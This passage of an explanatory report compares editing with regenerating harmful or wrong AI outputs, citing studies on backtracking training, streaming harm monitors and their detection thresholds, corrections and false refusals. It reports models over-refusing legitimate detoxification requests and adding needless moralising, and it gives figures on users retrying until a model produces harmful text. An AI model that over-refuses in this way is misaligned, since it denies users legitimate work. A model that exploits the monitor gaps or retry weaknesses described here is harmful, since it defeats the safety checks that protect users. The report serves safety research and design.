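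Better explanations of the error also helped. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it explained the error itself, and 52.6% of the time when a human programmer explained it. With a human explanation, GPT-4 could therefore make many repairs that it couldn't work out alone. This was a small study of a model from 2023, and current models are far better at finding mistakes in code.

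### People who edit AI drafts

Doctors know enough to answer patients themselves, so comparing their own replies with the AI drafts they edit can show what the draft changes. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors answered invented patient messages, then edited GPT-4's replies until they were fit to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160.

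The content of the replies changed as well as their length. Chen and colleagues sorted the content into ten categories. The edited replies differed clearly from those the doctors wrote themselves, but not measurably from GPT-4's drafts. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts less often included instructions to come in for an examination, and more often included background information and advice on coping at home. In 11 of 156 ratings, the doctors judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Most of these drafts were wrong about how urgent the case was or failed to convey it.

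Doctors also agreed more on what to include when they edited the same GPT-4 drafts than when they wrote their own replies. Agreement rose from 0.10, little better than chance, to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More consistent advice may be good for patients, but it may also mean that the doctors adopted GPT-4's view of each case. The study compares kinds of content, so it doesn't show how many dangerous errors survived the editing.

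The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in advice rather than in a draft. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time. Correct suggestions probably helped, so the radiologists might have scored below 80% without any, but following wrong advice with the mammogram in front of them is still a serious failure.

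In everyday work, clinicians often avoid keeping a draft's errors by ignoring the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals at a New York health system, found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in trials of AI drafts nearly always had to edit the ones they used. These findings show that professionals notice many unsuitable drafts, but they provide little evidence about the errors in the drafts professionals accept.

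The best evidence in favour of human editors comes from *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), which had people and models revise answers under the same rules and without new information. On multiple-choice maths questions, the average person's score rose from 83% to 88%, while the scores of five models hardly changed. When guessing a film reviewer's rating, people made smaller errors after revising, while all five models made larger ones. People also tended to improve answers that models had written. Tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern for models.

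But people had more room to improve. Even after revision, the average person's film ratings were less accurate than the first attempts of four of the five models. Tao and colleagues argue that models can't gain from rereading their own answers because those answers contain no new information about the right one. People's answers gave them no new information either, yet they improved, perhaps because they used the second look to reread the question.

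These results are compatible with those from the cancer doctors. A film rating is one number, so a reader can easily form an opinion and compare it with the draft. A reply of 169 words has many more parts to check, and if it omits advice to come in, nothing in the text marks the omission.

### What the editor has to go on

Three things might help an editor find and fix a draft's errors: evidence from outside the draft, the location of the error, and a test of whether the new version is right. The studies differ in which of these they provided.

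| Study | Outside evidence | Location of the error | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, no answer key | No | No | No | Accuracy fell |
| Huang and colleagues, with the key | No | No | Yes | Accuracy rose |
| Tsui, models' own errors | No | No | No | Models caught few |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | No | No | Usually worse than no draft |
| Laban and colleagues, request repeated | Yes, the missing facts | No | No | Partial recovery |
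| Verma | No | No, only a failing case | Yes | No better than asking again |
| Olausson and colleagues, human explanations | No | Yes | Yes | More repairs succeeded |
| Tao and colleagues | No | No | No | People improved, models didn't |
| Chen and colleagues, cancer doctors | No | No | No | Content stayed close to the draft |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Yes, the mammogram | No | No | Wrong advice often prevailed |

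Tests help someone who starts again as much as someone who edits. In Verma's study, every group could stop once a program passed, and the models that never saw their failed program did at least as well as those that got the test results. Tests are also rare outside code and mathematics, and no one can run Dana's summary to check whether it is fair.

Evidence helps only if the editor uses it to question the draft. The radiologists could see the mammogram and still often followed the wrong suggestion. Fact-correction editors such as RARR reduce this risk by checking claims one at a time.

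Only the programmers' explanations described the error precisely, and they covered both what was wrong and where. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 33.3% to 52.6% came from knowing the location alone. Knowing the location also lets an editor remove the error before anyone builds on it, as in the experiment where models completed filtered maths answers.

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because there is no sentence to look up or mark as wrong. If a draft reply gives sensible tips for managing a fever at home but doesn't tell a patient on chemotherapy to go to hospital, a doctor could check every sentence and still approve the reply. The gap would be easier to see if the doctor decided what to advise before reading the draft.

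## Starting again: how far back to go and what it costs

An operator can have a language model start again by discarding some or all of a harmful answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a household budget, and the model writes 400 useful words followed by a sneering sentence about people on benefits. The operator has four options.

| Option | What the user gets | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
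| Stop | 400 words that break off | The rest of the answer |
| Reset to the beginning | A new answer | The 400 useful words |
| Go back to a chosen point | The 400 words and a new ending | Only the sneering sentence |
| Refuse | A refusal | The whole answer |

The model has to go back to before the first passage that the harm depends on. If an earlier paragraph already assumed that people on benefits are lazy, going back to just before the insult isn't far enough, because the model would continue from that assumption. In the summary of Dana's year, the first sentence already implies that she is usually late, so the model has to start over from the beginning.

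### Resetting to the beginning

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to take back harmful answers. When a model detects that its answer is becoming harmful, it writes a special marker and starts a new answer. Software then deletes the part of the answer before the marker. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging workers to use violence. An ordinary model writes it, while the retrained model writes only "Sure," before it resets, so almost no text is wasted. It then asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

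The user never sees the discarded text, but Zhang and colleagues leave it in the model's context because it may help the model write something safer. Resetting is therefore a kind of rewriting, even though it looks like regeneration to the user.

On 1,033 requests meant to draw out harmful answers, the share of harmful answers fell from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B. The models reset far more often than they would have given harmful answers, in 61% and 50% of cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets discarded acceptable text. For the Llama model, users waited about one second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. These slowdowns apply to requests that often trigger a reset, and the models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

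### Going back to the faulty passage

BSAFE, the method mentioned earlier for avoiding such waste, has the model correct one passage and carry on:

1. The model writes a marker naming the kind of harm, such as toxicity or bias.
2. It copies out the harmful passage, to identify what needs replacing.
3. It writes a second marker and a harmless replacement.
4. It continues the answer.

Operators can make each marker more or less likely. For example, a researcher testing a model's medical knowledge could switch off the marker for medical information.

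Sel and colleagues tested BSAFE on 100 texts that had already turned harmful, and Gemini 2.0 judged how each model continued them. Ordinary instruction-tuned models continued harmfully in 52% to 69% of cases, and models trained with BSAFE in 6% to 9%. They also tested resetting on one model, Gemma 2 9B. Its continuations were harmful 52% of the time with neither method, 45% with resetting and 9% with BSAFE.

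This is weaker evidence against resetting than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written after a reset were almost always harmless, so the 45% probably means the model often failed to reset. The training examples for resetting are typically responses to harmful requests, but many of these texts seem to have begun as answers to ordinary questions. One example given to the judge is an answer about public schools that turns into an attack on Islam. BSAFE's training examples, by contrast, had the same pattern as the test. The test also measured only harm, so a replacement that dropped half the useful advice would have passed.

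There seems to be no published study in which the same judges compare local edits of harmful outputs with true regenerations. The BSAFE test and Park's comparison of span edits with free rewrites come close, but a model that resets can usually still see the harmful draft, as Park's model could. Adapting the code-repair experiments to harmful text would require judges to rate both the remaining harm and the content that survives.

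*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to BSAFE, found that the original training examples made answers worse. On ordinary chat requests, a model trained on them won 28.2% of comparisons against a standard model. The new examples insert a harmful passage into a good answer, so the right continuation is already known. A model trained on these won 49.4% of comparisons, about even.

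The new method also drops the copying step. The model writes how many of the preceding word pieces to delete, and software removes them before they reach the user. This saves about 70 word pieces and 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per correction. Further training rewards the model as follows:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a harmless answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
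| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves harm in place without trying to delete it | −1 |

A failed correction costs much less than no correction, so the model has a reason to try even when it may not succeed.

On a set of harmful requests, this model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, compared with 24% for an ordinary model. The rate rose to 7% when the researchers blocked deletions in the middle of an answer, and to 18% when they blocked all deletions. Going back partway therefore seems to matter, although the test may exaggerate the effect because the model had learned to rely on deletions.

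Here too, the deleted text stays in the model's context. The wrong maths drafts described earlier made models more likely to repeat the same mistakes, but here the new text is mostly harmless, probably because these models have learned to recognise and avoid particular kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues expect false statements and faulty reasoning to be harder to recognise, so the same approach may work less well for a wrong dose than for an insult.

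### Correcting the text in place

A person can also find the error and correct it before the model continues. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the user corrects the faulty passage inside the model's answer and deletes whatever depends on it. The model then continues from the corrected text, without the old version in its context. In the syrup example, the user would correct the dose per kg and delete the calculation that follows, and the model would recalculate the volume.

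The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In the first, the user describes the error in a new message. In the second, the new message contains the corrected text, but the whole earlier conversation stays in view. The table gives the share of questions solved after nine rounds of corrections.

| Model and questions | First answer | Error described in a message | Corrected text in a message | Corrected in place |
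|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, maths | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, science | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

The last two columns use the same correction method and differ mainly in whether the model can still see its old answers. Removing the old answers raised the score by 1.6 to 8 points, which is further evidence that seeing old drafts worsens a model's performance.

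GPT-5-mini simulated the user in these tests, using feedback from a model that knew the correct answers. The results therefore show how well models use corrections, but show little about how easily anyone would find the errors. In one check on maths problems, only 40.6% of GPT-5-mini's edits were appropriate, mostly because it repaired the error incompletely or deleted the wrong amount afterwards, so a careful person might get better results.

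Choi and colleagues also asked 15 people who had written academic papers to correct a model's summaries of papers they knew. Participants rated in-place correction above sending messages on all five measures, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. When a message made the model rewrite everything, it sometimes changed parts they hadn't mentioned or undid edits they had accepted, so they had to read the whole summary again. But in-place correction was tedious when many small things needed removing, and hard when they didn't know what to write instead. They rated a combination of the two methods highest, and many used messages to restructure the summary and then fixed details by hand.

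These were errors in summaries and exam questions, not insults or dangerous advice. Still, anyone who has to approve a harmful text also has to reread it.

### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it. A monitor that checks only finished answers must either make the user wait or let the user read a harmful answer before withdrawing it. A streaming monitor checks the text as it appears.

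Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built such a monitor and a dataset to train it, called FineHarm, with about 29,000 requests and answers. A language model labelled each sentence of the answers as harmful or harmless. The researchers then marked all the content words, such as nouns and verbs, in the harmful sentences as harmful. This method is crude, since it marks both "table" and "kill" in a threat, but they found it more reliable than asking a model to pick out the harmful words.

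The monitor scores each token and stops the answer once it has flagged *k* of them. As *k* rises from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that are harmful rises from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers it catches falls from about 99% to 91%. A service for children might choose a lower *k* than a customer help desk.

The monitor stopped harmful answers after processing an average of 18% of their text. Training it on unfinished text greatly reduced false alarms. Its largest version wrongly stopped about 2% of harmless answers, compared with 37% for a model of the same size trained only on complete answers.

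Stopping a harmful answer quickly still lets the user read its beginning. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by holding back each sentence until a monitor has checked it. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so the delay is small. The monitor caught 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point.

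At that false alarm rate, most interruptions could be mistakes. If 100 of every 10,000 answers were harmful (an invented figure), the monitor would catch about 90 of them early but would also interrupt about 730 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Ordinary conversations may cause fewer false alarms than the test material, which included sensitive requests. But if most interruptions are mistakes, going back one sentence and continuing is better than refusing, because the user loses little when the monitor is wrong.

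Some mistakes are hard to avoid because the monitor checks an answer before it is complete. *FreoStream* (2026) describes monitors that block sensitive but harmless text and also miss harm in answers to disguised requests. An answer about a famous poisoning, for example, may begin the same way whether it goes on to describe the trial or how the poison was prepared.

What to do after stopping also depends on the request. In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers were responses to harmful requests. More than half of the sentences in these answers were labelled harmless, but refusing such requests loses little because harmless sentences, such as the introduction to a guide to poaching, have little use without the rest. The budget question is different because the user asked for something legitimate and most of the answer provided it.

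### Text that someone has already read

If a user has already read a harmful passage, removing it from the screen may not undo its effect. Psychologists have found that false information often continues to influence people after an explicit correction, a pattern called the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that a waterworks shut down after a company dumped toxic chemicals, and then read that there is no evidence against the company. Many still tend to agree that the company should take responsibility.

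According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022), corrections usually reduce people's reliance on false information, but often not to the level of people who never saw it. This is a good reason to check a sentence before showing it rather than withdrawing it afterwards.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested one explanation with 435 people. They suggest that readers build a mental picture of an event and revise it only partly after a correction. Some participants learned before reading each statement whether it came from a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and others learned this afterwards. Credibility affected participants' later judgements only if they learned about it before reading. A label below a finished answer warning that the source may be unreliable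 might therefore do little.

Advance warnings aren't reliable either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) found that discrediting an AI source beforehand didn't significantly reduce people's reliance on its false claims, but correcting the claims afterwards did. The false claims were about as influential as similar ones written by people.

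Earlier studies reviewed by Hey and colleagues found that a correction works better if it supplies another explanation, such as a different cause for the event, though the original error often still has some influence. If a chatbot has shown a user a wrong dose, it should probably say "The 500 mg I gave earlier was wrong, and the right dose is 50 mg" instead of silently changing the number. A user who has stopped reading and gone to get the medicine may also miss a silent change.

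The evidence is mixed for claims about a person's character. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) suggests that a retracted claim may keep affecting people's impressions only when it fits with what else they have read about the person. A manager might therefore discount a retracted remark about Dana's emails in an otherwise fair summary, but keep believing it if the summary still implies that she is late and wasteful. Correcting usable instructions is no remedy, because a reader who has copied them can still follow them.

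### When a new answer is no better

A fresh attempt isn't necessarily safer than the first. If a model always picks the most likely next word, it will give the same answer to the same request, so a different answer requires some randomness. But when Zhang and colleagues added randomness to their models without resetting, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% for Llama and from 10.8% to 25.2% for Gemma.

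They also allowed these models two attempts and kept the safer answer. If each of Llama's attempts had an independent 14.4% chance of being harmful, both would be harmful about 2% of the time. The actual share was higher than 2.8%, the rate for a single answer from the Llama model that could reset. Gemma's figures show the same pattern. Harmful answers must therefore be concentrated on certain requests, where a retry is less likely to help than the average suggests. Those requests may need to be changed or given to a different model.

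A user who wants a harmful answer can also keep trying. Given ten attempts at each request, the ordinary Llama model produced at least one harmful answer to 66% of the requests, compared with 16% for the model that could reset. These models had much less safety training than commercial ones, so the exact rates don't apply to current products.

A new answer can also lose good content and introduce new errors. The second budget answer might leave out the best saving tip or get a tax rate wrong, and someone who checked only that the sneer was gone would miss either problem.

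The model may also refuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, nine models refused 3% to 32% of requests to detoxify hate speech. Answers that added unnecessary moralising counted as refusals, so some of them may have contained a usable rewrite. The share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the original data, and the share about religion was 1.49 times as high. Swear words seemed to matter less, since only about 20% of the refused texts in the collection with the most refusals contained any.

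These refusals are mainly a problem for rewriting. Regeneration avoids them unless the user's own request contains hateful text, as when someone asks for a summary of abusive comments. The researchers cut refusals for English texts from 11.78% to 1.09% by translating the texts into Chinese, detoxifying them and translating them back. However, each translation can change the meaning.

### What editing and regenerating cost

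An operator can compare editing and regenerating by adding up the cost of each attempt and of checking it. Checking a regenerated answer costs more because someone has to read all of it, while checking an edit to one sentence may require reading only that sentence.

| | Edit | Regenerate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 60% | 90% |
| Cost of an attempt | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| Cost of checking it | 2 cents | 8 cents |
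| Total per attempt | 3 cents | 12 cents |

If each new answer has the same independent chance of success, regenerating until one succeeds costs an average of 12/0.9, or about 13.3 cents. Repeated edits are less likely to be independent, because a failed edit often means the harm isn't in the words the editor changed. Suppose the operator therefore tries only one edit and regenerates if it fails. The average cost is then 3 + 0.4 × 13.3, or about 8.3 cents, which is 5 cents less than regenerating straight away.

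More generally, let *q* be the chance that the edit succeeds. Trying it first saves money if

- cost of the edit and its check < *q* × average cost of regenerating

With these numbers, *q* has to be above 3/13.3, or about 23%. An editor deleting "idiot" will easily exceed that, but one trying to make Dana's summary fair by changing a few words may not.

The result changes if the edit affects the rest of the answer, as when later calculations use a corrected dose. Someone then has to check the whole text, which raises the cost of the edit from 3 cents to 9. Trying the edit first is then cheaper only if *q* is above about 68%, so at 60% it would be cheaper to regenerate immediately.

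Checks also miss some failures. Suppose a check catches 90% of failed attempts and never rejects a good one. If the operator edits first, 4.4% of final answers will still be harmful, compared with 1.1% if the operator always regenerates, because edits fail more often in this example and so more failures get past the check. Editing first now saves about 5.4 cents per answer but lets through 3.3 more harmful answers per hundred, so it is worthwhile only if each missed answer costs less than about $1.65. An operator might accept that when the harm is a leftover rude word, but not when it is a wrong dose.
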